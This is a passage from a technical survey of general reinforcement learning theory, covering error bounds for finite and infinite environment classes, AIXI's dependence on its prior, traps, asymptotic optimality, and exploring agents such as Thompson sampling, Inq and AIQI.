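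If the true environment is never discarded, the agent eventually comes within any chosen ε of optimal and stays there. By Hutter's generalised merging theorem, the agent discards every false candidate whose forecasts don't merge with the true ones under the policy it is following. Eventually, the remaining candidates all assign nearly the same value to this policy. The most promising of them has an optimal value at least as high as the true environment's, so the agent's policy must be nearly optimal. The agent has to reselect its candidate at every step, because a stochastic candidate can stop being the most promising without being discarded. The theorem doesn't limit the number of errors along the way.

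Later algorithms combine optimism with a similar exclusion rule. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) keeps every model whose log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data) is within β of the highest. This corresponds to a threshold of z = e^(−β). *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) adapts the method to quantum systems whose hidden state carries over from one step to the next.

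### A bound for random environments

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) bounds the number of errors an agent makes. An agent's sample complexity is a number of ε-errors that it exceeds with only a small probability δ, whichever environment in the class is true. The paper's agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), deliberately tests the candidate environments against each other.

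MERL looks for the two surviving candidates that disagree most about the value of some policy. If their predictions differ by more than ε/4, at least one is wrong by more than ε/8, and MERL follows that policy for a fixed number of steps, about 67 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. It compares the rewards it received with both predictions and keeps a running total of each candidate's errors. When a total becomes too large to attribute to chance, MERL discards the candidate. If no two survivors differ by more than ε/4, MERL follows the policy that is best for the first survivor on its list, which must be nearly optimal.

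The test uses total rewards because a history never repeats in a general environment. An agent in a simpler environment could return to the same state many times and count what happened next, but MERL can't.

For N candidates, the number of ε-errors is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln²[ N / (δε(1 − γ)) ]

With everything else fixed, the bound grows as N·log² N, only slightly faster than the number of candidates, N. Halving ε roughly quadruples the bound, because small differences between averages take many observations to detect. The constants in the proof are so large that with 10 candidates, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps, compared with 415 in the deterministic case. The result is therefore useful for understanding how the bound grows, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how long learning takes.

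Sunehag and Hutter consider MERL's exploration irrational. MERL may test an option worth between 0 and 0.3, even when another is certain to be worth 0.9, because its candidate environments assign the first option different values. An optimistic agent would not test it. Sunehag and Hutter combine MERL's exclusion test with optimistic choices and prove a similar bound, but only for γ = 0, when the agent considers only the next reward. They conjecture that the bound also holds for larger γ. MERL therefore has the stronger guarantee, although the optimistic agent's choices are easier to defend.

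### Doors

In some classes, the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to the number of candidate environments. Suppose there are N doors and the agent opens one at each step. One door always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, so there are N candidate environments. Opening a wrong door eliminates only one of them. Whatever order a deterministic agent chooses, the rewarding door may be the last one it tries, after N − 1 mistakes. Choosing the order at random reduces the average to (N − 1)/2, which is still proportional to N.

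A forecaster with N equally weighted deterministic candidates makes at most log₂ N mistakes, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most 10. But if an agent has to find the right door, and each of the 1,024 candidates has a different correct door, it may open 1,023 wrong ones first.

Lattimore and colleagues use a noisy version of this problem to prove a lower bound. Each environment has N actions, one of which is slightly better than the others, and a different action is the best one in each environment. No agent can guarantee fewer errors than the order of

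N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(1/δ)

Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches MERL's upper bound, so no agent can do much better on finite classes in general.

If there are infinitely many doors and door k pays, an agent that opens them in order makes k − 1 wrong tries first. This number is finite for every k, but no single bound holds for all k. After any finite number of tries, infinitely many doors remain unopened, and the paying door may be one of them.

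The standard model allows only finitely many actions, so it excludes infinitely many doors. But the bound can also fail with two levers, Left and Right. Suppose exactly one lever gives a reward of 1 at each step, and each candidate specifies which one, with the reward always on Left from some step onward. These candidates correspond to the binary sequences that eventually become all zeros. No forecaster has a single limit on its mistakes that holds for all of those sequences, and the same argument rules out such a limit for the agent.

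### Which infinite classes have a common bound

An infinite class can have a common bound if finitely many of its members approximate all the others. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy can have between them after any history. If a class is compact under this distance, for any ε finitely many groups cover it, each containing only environments within ε of a central one. A modified version of MERL tests these groups instead of individual environments. Its bound has the same form, but N is now the number of groups, and only errors larger than 2ε count.

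Whether a class has a common bound depends more on the distances between its environments than on whether it is countable. There are uncountably many two-lever machines that pay with fixed but unknown probabilities, but they have a common bound because a sufficiently fine grid of probabilities has a point close to every machine. The class of environments with infinitely many doors is countable, but no finite set of groups of similar environments can cover it. With γ = 0.9, always opening door 7 is worth 10 if door 7 pays and nothing otherwise, so each environment is far from all the others.

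Lattimore and colleagues note that the class of all computable environments is not compact and has no common bound either. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for this class. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value to converge to zero.

Compactness is sufficient but not necessary for a common bound on errors. Suppose Left always gives a reward of 1, and in the k-th candidate Right gives a reward of 1 at step k and 0 at every other step. Any two of these candidates are at least 1 apart, so this infinite class is not compact. But an agent that always pulls Left never makes an error in any of them.

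An exact criterion for which classes can be learned is hard to find even for bandit problems, where an action affects only the immediate reward. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) gives one for rewards with random noise. It also reports a 2023 result by Hanneke and Yang that, for some classes, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to decide whether a nearly optimal action can be found in a finite number of tries. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) proves that a measure of a class's complexity cannot be an exact criterion if finite parts of the class are enough to show that the measure is large. The usual measures in learning theory all have this property.

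### Environments built from shared laws

In the doors example, a failed attempt eliminates only one candidate, but in many other classes a single observation can eliminate a large share of the candidates. For example, an agent that learns where an action leads from one state can reject every environment in which it leads elsewhere. Lattimore and colleagues point out that their bound is very weak for environments with a finite number of observable states. The number of groups needed to cover this class in a natural way grows exponentially with the number of states, while the bounds for specialised algorithms grow at most with its square.

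Sunehag and Hutter generalise this idea with what they call laws. They describe each observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law takes the history and the next action and predicts some of the features, leaving the others blank. A set of laws defines an environment if, in every situation, at least one law predicts each feature and no two laws predict different values for the same feature.

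In their example, an observation consists of m features, each permanently 0 or 1. There are 2^m possible environments but only 2m laws, such as "feature 3 is 1". The agent would see all m features after one step, so it would have little left to learn. Suppose instead that there are m rooms with two levers each, and in each room one lever always gives a reward and the other never does. There are again 2^m environments and 2m laws, such as "in room 3, Left gives a reward". If the agent pulls Left in room 3 and gets no reward, it can discard that law and the half of the remaining environments in which it holds.

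Every observation that contradicts an environment also contradicts one of its laws. The laws of the true environment always survive. If there are |T| laws and every environment needs at least l of them, there can be at most |T| − l contradictions, so the number of ε-errors is at most

(|T| − l) · ln[ 1/(ε(1 − γ)) ] / (1 − γ)

In the rooms example, |T| is 2m and l is m, so there are at most m contradictions. (Laws that the agent already knows, such as how the rooms connect, add the same amount to both numbers.) For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are:

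| Rooms | Environments | Laws | Bound from counting environments | Bound from counting laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 322 | 138 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 47,111 | 461 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | about 48 million | 921 |

The optimistic agent acts the same whether it discards laws or whole environments, because the same environments remain. Laws give a better way to count its errors, and they let the agent store 40 laws instead of a million environments. Any class can be described by laws, if necessary with one law for each environment, but this may not help. In the doors example, no set of laws can reduce the bound below N − 1 wrong tries.

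The agent still has to find the most promising combination of laws. *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) treats this search as a single planning problem in which the agent chooses both an action and the laws that will determine its result. There are still very many possible plans, so having few laws reduces the errors more than the computation.

They also allow some features to be uncertain. In their example, an agent walks from its office to a coffee machine. Deterministic laws predict where the agent will end up, while a known correlation gives the probability that the machine is crowded, which is lower after five on a Friday. Only the deterministic predictions can lead the agent to discard a law, so the number of laws still bounds the number of contradictions. Sunehag and Hutter's *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of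 Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the approach to stochastic laws, again with bounds proportional to the number of laws.

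## Can an agent that holds the whole infinite class at once learn to act well?

A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI gives positive weight to every environment in an infinite class, so it always considers the true hypothesis. But as Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), it learns the value of its own policy and generally not the value of actions it never tries.

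### A reward at the end of a line

Sunehag and Hutter give an example with six states in a row. The agent starts in the leftmost state and moves one state to the left or right at each step. If it tries to move past either end, it stays where it is. The leftmost state gives a reward of 0 and each of the four middle states gives −1. The rightmost state gives +1 in environment ν₁ and −1 in environment ν₂. Neither environment is simpler, so suppose both have weight 1/2.

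With γ = 0.9, walking to the last state and staying there is worth 3.12 in ν₁. In ν₂, the agent would find a reward of −1 in the last state and walk back, which is worth −6.13. The average is −1.50, while staying in the first state is worth 0, so the Bayes-optimal agent stays there. It expects and receives a reward of 0 at every step. Both weights stay at 1/2 forever, because the two environments differ only in a state that the agent never visits.

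The agent would set out if ν₁ had a weight above 0.66. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, a weight of 0.09 is enough.

Adding an environment ν₃ in which the last state gives a very high reward also gets the agent moving. If this reward is 3 and all three environments have equal weights, the walk is worth 4.4 on average at γ = 0.9. The agent now walks to the end and finds out which environment it is in, even if ν₃ is false.

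Sunehag and Hutter generalise this into a theorem. If, from some time on, the best value achievable in the mixture ξ is at least as high as that in the true environment μ, then the Bayes-optimal agent eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best value in μ and stays there. This is because merging makes its policy worth nearly the same in μ as in ξ, where the policy is optimal. However, the best value in the mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the candidates' best values, so the condition fails when the true environment has a higher best value than the others.

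Sunehag and Hutter weaken the condition by giving the agent several mixtures over the whole class, for example one for each of several programming languages. The agent follows the best policy for whichever mixture gives the highest expected reward. At any given time, only one of the mixtures has to give an expected reward at least as high as the best achievable in the true environment.

### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

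To describe what an agent might achieve in general, Lattimore and Hutter define two standards. Write G(t) for the gap at step t, the difference between the best value achievable in μ from the current history and the value of the agent's own policy. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment of the class,

G(t) → 0

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap goes to zero:

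[ G(1) + G(2) + … + G(n) ] / n → 0

In random environments, or for agents that choose at random, these limits must hold with probability 1. Strong optimality implies weak optimality, but a weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time.

For example, suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good one otherwise. It makes only 20 bad pulls in its first million steps, and its average gap goes to zero, so it is weakly optimal. But with γ = 0.9, each bad pull creates a gap of at least 1 out of a maximum value of 10, however late it comes, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

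Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal for the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, and that his result holds for any Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Orseau's key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A simple class of environments shows how this can happen. Left always gives a reward of 0.5. In environment νₖ, for each k ≥ 1, Right gives 0 before step k and 1 from step k on. In one further environment, Right always gives 0. The agent gives this last environment weight 1/2 and each νₖ weight 2^(−k−1).

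If the agent tries Right at step t and gets nothing, it can rule out every νₖ with k ≤ t. The probability that Right will ever pay is then 1/(2^t + 1), which is 1/17 after a failed try at step 4. As on the earlier machine, another try is never worthwhile at γ = 0.9 once this probability is below 1/11, so the agent only pulls Left after that. If Right starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent never finds out and collects half of the available reward from then on.

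### Priors that freeze behaviour

Leike and Hutter show that a prior can be much worse than this while still giving every computable environment positive weight. Take any computable policy π, for instance one that always does the same thing. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν sends it to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

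ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior dogmatic.

While the agent follows π, the environment ν and the mixture ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The relative weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is 99% for ε = 0.01. With values scaled between 0 and 1, any deviation from π is worth at most 0.0099. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so.

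In a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half right. The threat of hell doesn't work if the agent cares only about the next reward, because it would then lose almost nothing by going there.

The dogmatic prior does little harm to prediction. Every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its original weight, so for ε = 0.01 the bound on the total prediction error rises by only ln 200, or about 5.3. This increase stays the same however long a forecaster keeps predicting, but an agent that acts may never do anything that would correct the prior.

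For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which all policies are equally good. It comes from a reference computer that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits until the agent's life ends, so the actions do not affect what the agent expects.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the reference computers behind these priors are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the computer to be easy to simulate on some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. The result shows that giving the true environment positive weight is not enough to guarantee that AIXI behaves well, but it doesn't show that AIXI would behave badly under a typical prior.

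### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that for the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that never does anything.

Suppose some rival does better than π in one environment. Then the two policies must first choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it isn't at least as good as π in every environment. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one short history and one action. The same argument works for much smaller classes, such as partially observable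 models with finitely many states.

AIXI still has the highest average value over all computable environments, weighted by its own prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as possible when the weights come from a different prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of prior.

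### Traps

Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on a prior in this way, but like the error bounds for finite classes, it doesn't count losses that the agent can't undo. Suppose Left always gives a reward of 0.5, while Right leads either to heaven or to hell, as in Hutter's example. Pulling Left gives no information about which, and the agent gives heaven a probability of 1%. With γ = 0.9, pulling Right is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and pulling Left forever is worth 5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls Right.

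An asymptotically optimal agent has to pull Right eventually, because if Right leads to heaven, avoiding it leaves a gap of 5 at every step. By its own estimate, the agent will therefore end up in hell with 99% probability. There its gap is zero, so it counts as optimal from then on.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) is about the danger of such exploration.

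AIXI is sometimes right to stop exploring. Refusing to explore is sensible when a lever might lead to hell, but if the lever starts giving reward at step 1,000, an agent that refuses loses half of all future reward, when it could have checked occasionally and given up very little. Asymptotic optimality requires exploration in both cases because it doesn't account for what the agent can lose permanently.

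### When the agent can recover

The promise is more useful if the agent can recover from its mistakes. In 2008, Ryabko and Hutter proposed a condition called value-stability. Roughly, it requires that after any history, some policy can still achieve the best long-run average reward, and that the reward lost while recovering grows more slowly than the time already spent. They proved that for any countable class of value-stable environments, some agent achieves the best long-run average in all of them. Sunehag and Hutter also mention a stricter condition for a safe environment, under which the best achievable value is the same after every possible history, so a small gap always means a good outcome.

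Leike and colleagues use a condition they call recoverability. It compares an agent that follows the best policy from the beginning with one that follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values after those t steps goes to zero as t grows.

An agent's regret is the expected total undiscounted reward it has missed compared with the best policy. Leike and colleagues prove that if the environment is recoverable and the agent's expected gap goes to zero, its regret per step goes to zero. The result also requires that the discount weights are always positive and decreasing, and that the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps that contains nearly all the discount weight, grows more slowly than time.

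A constant γ meets these requirements on the discount weights but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps without reward to walk back from the wrong room. With γ = 0.9, it loses 88% of the best value, whether it makes the mistake at step 10 or step 10 million. To satisfy recoverability, the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery as time passes.

The delay matters less over time if the agent becomes more patient. Leike and colleagues suggest giving a reward at step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t. If the agent ignores the last 1% of the weight, it then looks about 940 steps ahead at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step one million. With a growing horizon, a finite-state model is recoverable if the agent can always get back to the states that matter.

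An ordinary Bayes-optimal agent can learn to act well in some of these classes. Lattimore and Hutter recall an earlier theorem that if some policy closes the gap to the optimal value on every possible history in a class, AIXI does so too. Leike and Hutter give the example of ergodic Markov decision processes, where the current state contains everything relevant and the agent can always return to any state. A Bayes-optimal agent with an ever-growing horizon is strongly asymptotically optimal in these environments. The theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments because that class is far too varied.

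### Why a deterministic agent cannot be strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no policy is strongly optimal for all computable environments. The proof uses two environments that the agent can't tell apart, and it assumes that the discount weights are computable, as they are for any constant γ.

In the environment μ, Up always gives a reward of 0.5 and Down always gives 0. The best policy plays Up forever, which is worth 5 when γ = 0.9. Playing three Downs in a row lowers this value by 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 1.36. If the agent did this infinitely often, the gap between its value and the best policy's value would keep returning to at least this level. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop playing three Downs in a row after some step T.

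Now let ν be an environment identical to μ until step T. After that, Down gives 0 until the agent has played it three times in a row, and then it gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never plays Down three times in a row after T, so it sees exactly what it would see in μ. It earns at most 5, while a policy that always plays Down is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The gap never falls below 2.29, so the agent isn't strongly optimal in ν.

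The proof also covers incomputable agents, because the program for ν needs only the number T, not the agent's policy. It also applies to Sunehag and Hutter's agent with several mixtures. That agent would be strongly optimal in any environment where one of the mixtures always gives a high enough estimate of future reward. Since the agent is deterministic, no finite set of mixtures can meet this condition for every computable environment.

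This argument doesn't rule out weak optimality, because the agent can keep exploring at an ever lower rate. But Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic computable agent can achieve it. If a program computes the agent's actions, a computable environment can run that program and reward only the action the agent doesn't choose.

Very patient agents also fail. If the reward at step k has the weight 1/(k(k+1)), the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. To rule out a reward that requires a long run of Down actions, the agent would repeatedly have to explore for as many steps as it has already taken, which would take up a fixed share of its time. Under this weighting, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

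### Agents that keep exploring

Several agents learn to act well in every environment of a countable class by exploring more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. They have different guarantees about the gap between their performance and optimal performance.

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with random bursts (2011) | Random actions, in bursts of growing length | The average gap goes to zero | Deterministic environments, constant γ |
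| BayesExp (2013) | Phases that maximise information | The average gap goes to zero | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling (2016) | Follows a randomly drawn candidate | The expected gap goes to zero | Countable class containing the truth |
| Inq (2019) | Random exploration, more likely when it is informative | The gap goes to zero | Bounded horizon |
| AIQI (2026) | Random actions at a constant rate | The gap eventually stays at or below ε | Correct prediction of its own returns must be in its class |

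The agent with random bursts comes from Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper. It keeps an infinite list of deterministic environments and normally follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits the history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of exploration in which it acts at random for about ln t steps. It spends only about 100 of its first million steps exploring.

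This is enough because the agent eventually settles on one environment that no observation ever contradicts. If that environment's best policy were bad in the true environment for a fixed share of the time, infinitely many bursts of random actions would start at those times. Each burst would have a fixed positive chance of matching the true environment's best policy for the agent's full horizon. The results of such a match would contradict the environment the agent had settled on.

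BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, extends weak optimality to random environments. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy except in exploration phases, when it ignores reward and maximises expected information gain, which measures how much it expects its posterior weights to change. These phases take up a shrinking share of its time. Leike and colleagues note that BayesExp explores the class completely, so it learns to predict even the results of policies it doesn't follow.

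However, BayesExp may take actions that, according to its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that weak optimality is a good standard. Sunehag and Hutter classify BayesExp as irrational because it violates even their weaker conditions for accepting bets.

### Acting on a random draw

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, explores without a separate search for information. In the version that Leike and colleagues analyse, the agent repeats two steps:

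1. Draw one environment at random, using the posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.

The horizon contains all but a small fraction of the discount weight, and this fraction shrinks over time. With γ = 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, the agent follows each policy for 44 steps.

In the example where Right may start to give reward at an unknown step, the Bayes-optimal agent permanently stopped trying Right when the probability of success fell to 1/17. At the same probability, about one in every 17 of a Thompson-sampling agent's draws is an environment in which Right gives reward, so the agent still tries Right occasionally, though much less often after each failure.

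Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap goes to zero in every environment of the class, which they call asymptotic optimality in mean. After enough time, a finite group of candidates has almost all the posterior weight, and these candidates predict nearly the same results for the agent's own behaviour. But that behaviour includes following each candidate's best policy with some fixed probability. The candidates must therefore nearly agree about the results of one another's best policies. If μ is true and the agent draws ρ, and π_μ and π_ρ are the best policies for the two environments, then with high probability

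V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)

So the policy that the agent follows, π_ρ, is nearly as good in the true environment as the best policy there.

Optimality in mean allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the probability of making one at a given step goes to zero over time. Neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists it as weakly optimal.

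Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In one counterexample, the agent can earn 0.5 per step or take a two-step detour that may lead to a hidden reward. It takes the detour infinitely often. If there is no hidden reward, it would do better to turn back after the first step, but it is committed to the policy it drew, so it takes the second step too. With γ = 0.9, this puts it at least 0.45 below the optimal value each time.

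Thompson sampling can also explore when there is little to gain. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 other levers gives 1 while the rest give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 and equal weights always pulls the 0.99 lever, so over 1,000 steps it earns 10 units less than it would from the best lever. A Thompson-sampling agent tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 units.

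The choice of prior can reduce this drawback. In the broad class that AIXI uses, the mixture ξ is itself one of the candidates. If the agent gives ξ a weight of 99%, that weight never changes, and the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its draws. The remaining 1% still provides enough exploration for the guarantee.

### How random choices make strong optimality possible

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem rules out strong asymptotic optimality only for deterministic policies, because they defined a policy as a rule that picks one action for each history. Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality standards cited the theorem and listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. In 2016, Leike and colleagues pointed out this limit and noted that the question was open for agents that choose at random.

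The value of a random policy is an average over its future choices, so a small chance of exploring lowers it only slightly. Suppose an agent in the environment μ normally plays Up, but at each step t it plays Down with probability 1/ln t, independently of its earlier choices. With γ = 0.9, its gap is at most about 5/ln t, which is 0.36 at step one million and goes to zero. The probability of three Downs in a row is about 1/(ln t)³. These probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent plays three Downs in a row infinitely often. There is then no last such run, and so no step T from which to construct ν. A deterministic agent can't explore like this infinitely often while its gap goes to zero, because just before it explores, its gap includes the full loss from exploring.

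A fixed schedule of random exploration still doesn't guarantee strong optimality. Suppose three Downs in a row unlock a temporary bonus, but only if they begin at step 10, 100, 1,000 or a later power of ten. On the schedule above, the agent is expected to do this fewer than 0.1 times in total. It will probably never discover the bonus, and it will have a large gap at every later power of ten. These gaps prevent strong optimality, but they are rare enough not to prevent weak optimality.

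*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) solves this problem with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq is more likely to explore when it expects exploration to reveal more about which environment it is in. In the example, it could save its exploration for the powers of ten, when three Downs would be informative. As it learns, it expects further exploration to reveal less, so it explores less and the gap can go to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as its horizon is bounded. The same strategy is practical for simpler classes, so they also compared Inq with weakly optimal agents in small grid worlds.

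The 2026 agent AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) reaches a slightly weaker standard. Unlike the agents above, which all use models of the environment to plan, AIQI is model-free. It uses a Bayesian mixture to directly predict the return (the discounted sum of rewards) that will follow each possible action. It normally takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

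The agent learns an action's return only many steps later. Kim and Lee handle this delay by running N predictors in turn, each handling every N-th step. By the time a predictor's next turn comes, the return from its previous turn is known.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's gap eventually stays at or below any chosen ε, with probability 1. For γ = 0.9 and an ε of one tenth of the maximum value, their conditions allow an agent that takes a random action once every 1,000 steps, measures returns over 66 steps and uses 104 predictors. The gap need not go to zero, because the agent never reduces its exploration. But exploring at a constant rate ensures that the agent will eventually try any short sequence of actions, even if the opportunity comes only at steps that are powers of ten. At the exploration rate in this example, three random Downs in a row have a probability of one in eight billion at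 each opportunity, so the guarantee may take an extremely long time to have any effect.

AIQI also needs a different grain of truth. Its predictors must give positive weight to the true probabilities of its returns, which depend on its own future actions and therefore on the predictors themselves. Kim and Lee avoid this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. AIQI must also learn from its own behaviour. Kim and Lee construct a class in which AIXI could learn to act well by watching another policy, but AIQI could not.

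None of this protects the agent from traps. If AIQI has two actions and chooses between them at random once every 1,000 steps, it will take one that leads to hell after about 2,000 steps on average, even when it always predicts that the other is better. Its gap is then zero, which is consistent with the theorem.

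## How can an agent act well with a finite set that grows?

Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp learn to act well in an infinite class, but they start with a positive weight on every environment in it. Sunehag and Hutter show that an agent with a finite working set can also reach weak asymptotic optimality if the environments are deterministic and the set grows at a suitable rate. This means that the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero. Their theorem for random environments is weaker and does not guarantee this.

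### Choosing candidates and choosing actions

The agent consists of two functions. The hypothesis-generating function G takes the history h and returns a finite set of environments, the working set. The decision function f takes this set and returns an action:

a = f(G(h))

The decision function depends on the history h only through G, which selects the environments and updates each one to predict what comes after h.

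Many agents fit this description, including some that know the states of their environment and only have to learn how actions lead from one state to another.

| Agent | Working set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent | The mixture ξ, updated on the history | Best policy for the mixture |
| Optimist with a fixed finite class | Candidates that the history has not ruled out | Best policy for the most promising candidate |
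| Model Based Interval Estimation | Models whose probabilities lie within confidence intervals calculated from the history | Best policy for the most promising model |
| Best of Sampled Set | A few models drawn at random from the posterior | Best policy for a model that combines their most favourable parts |
| Optimist with a growing set | Surviving candidates and newcomers | Best policy for the most promising candidate |

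Sunehag and Hutter require the decision function to satisfy axioms of rational choice, and they design the hypothesis-generating function to keep the number of errors low. In line with Epicurus's advice, the second function may add environments in any way but may remove one only when observations have made it implausible.

The optimistic agent with a growing set uses no prior weights, so it doesn't have to assign a probability to each new hypothesis. In a deterministic class, the agent discards any new hypothesis that contradicts any part of the history. A hypothesis tailored to the past therefore has no advantage over any other hypothesis that fits.

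### Which bets an optimist accepts

A Bayes-optimal agent may never try a good lever, even if its class already contains a hypothesis under which that lever is good, so adding hypotheses would not make it explore enough. Sunehag and Hutter therefore use the optimistic decision function and justify it with a weaker set of axioms.

The axioms concern bets on an unknown outcome. A bet is a list of payoffs x = (x₁, …, xₘ), where the agent receives xⱼ if outcome j occurs. The other side of the bet is −x.

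| Strict rationality | Weak rationality |
|---|---|
| The agent accepts or rejects every bet. | The agent accepts or rejects every bet, and never does both. |
| It accepts x exactly when it rejects −x. | If it rejects x, it accepts −x. |
| If it accepts x and y, it accepts every positive combination of them. | If it rejects x and y, it rejects every positive combination of them. |
| It accepts every sure profit and doesn't reject it. | It rejects every sure loss. |

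Under the strict axioms, the bets the agent accepts fill one half of the space of all bets. The boundary between the halves determines a single list of probabilities, so the agent maximises expected utility.

Under the weak axioms, only the rejected bets form a convex cone, a set that contains every positive combination of its members. Apart from its boundary, a convex cone is the overlap of a collection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the bets whose expected payoff is zero or less under one list of probabilities. The agent therefore has a set of these lists and accepts a bet if at least one of them gives it a positive expected payoff.

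Suppose an agent has two probabilities for rain, 0.3 and 0.6. Bet A pays £1 if it rains and costs £1.20 if it doesn't. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.2 = £0.12 under the higher probability, so the agent accepts it. Bet B pays £1 if it stays dry and costs £1.20 if it rains. Its expected payoff is £0.34 under the lower probability, so the agent accepts it too. Together, the two bets lose £0.20 whatever the weather, and the agent would reject them as a package. An expected-utility maximiser would never accept both, because A requires a probability of rain above 0.545 and B requires one below 0.455.

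The optimist's preferences may also fail to be transitive. It may be willing to swap Z for Y and Y for X, but not Z for X. Sunehag and Hutter's rule still gives it a definite choice, which is the option with the highest expected payoff under any of its probability lists. The agent would be willing to swap any alternative for this option.

More seriously, the optimist ignores how plausible each surviving candidate is. Suppose Left is certain to give a reward of 0.5, and one candidate in a thousand predicts a reward of 1 for Right while the others predict 0. An agent that weights the candidates equally and maximizes only its expected next reward expects 0.001 from Right, so it pulls Left. The optimist pulls Right. If the one candidate is wrong, the optimist usually loses reward on a single step, but it can lose all future reward if Right is a trap. A growing set makes this danger worse, because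 a list of all computable environments includes one in which the first pull of any untried lever leads to heaven, and that environment will eventually enter the working set.

Swapping the roles of accepting and rejecting in the weak axioms produces a pessimist, which accepts a bet only if every one of its probability lists favours it. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a well-known theory of this kind in 1989. Sunehag and Hutter think caution suits a forecaster better than an agent that must act to learn.

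*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) objects that Sunehag and Hutter's axioms exclude many common algorithms, such as ε-greedy ones. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. The random action may be worse than another action under every candidate, and even a weakly rational agent would not take it. By this standard, AIQI is also irrational because it explores at random, even though Kim and Lee prove one of the strongest guarantees for it. The objection is a good one if the axioms are supposed to be a test for every sensible agent, but it is weaker if they only show that an optimist's choices are defensible.

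### When to admit another environment

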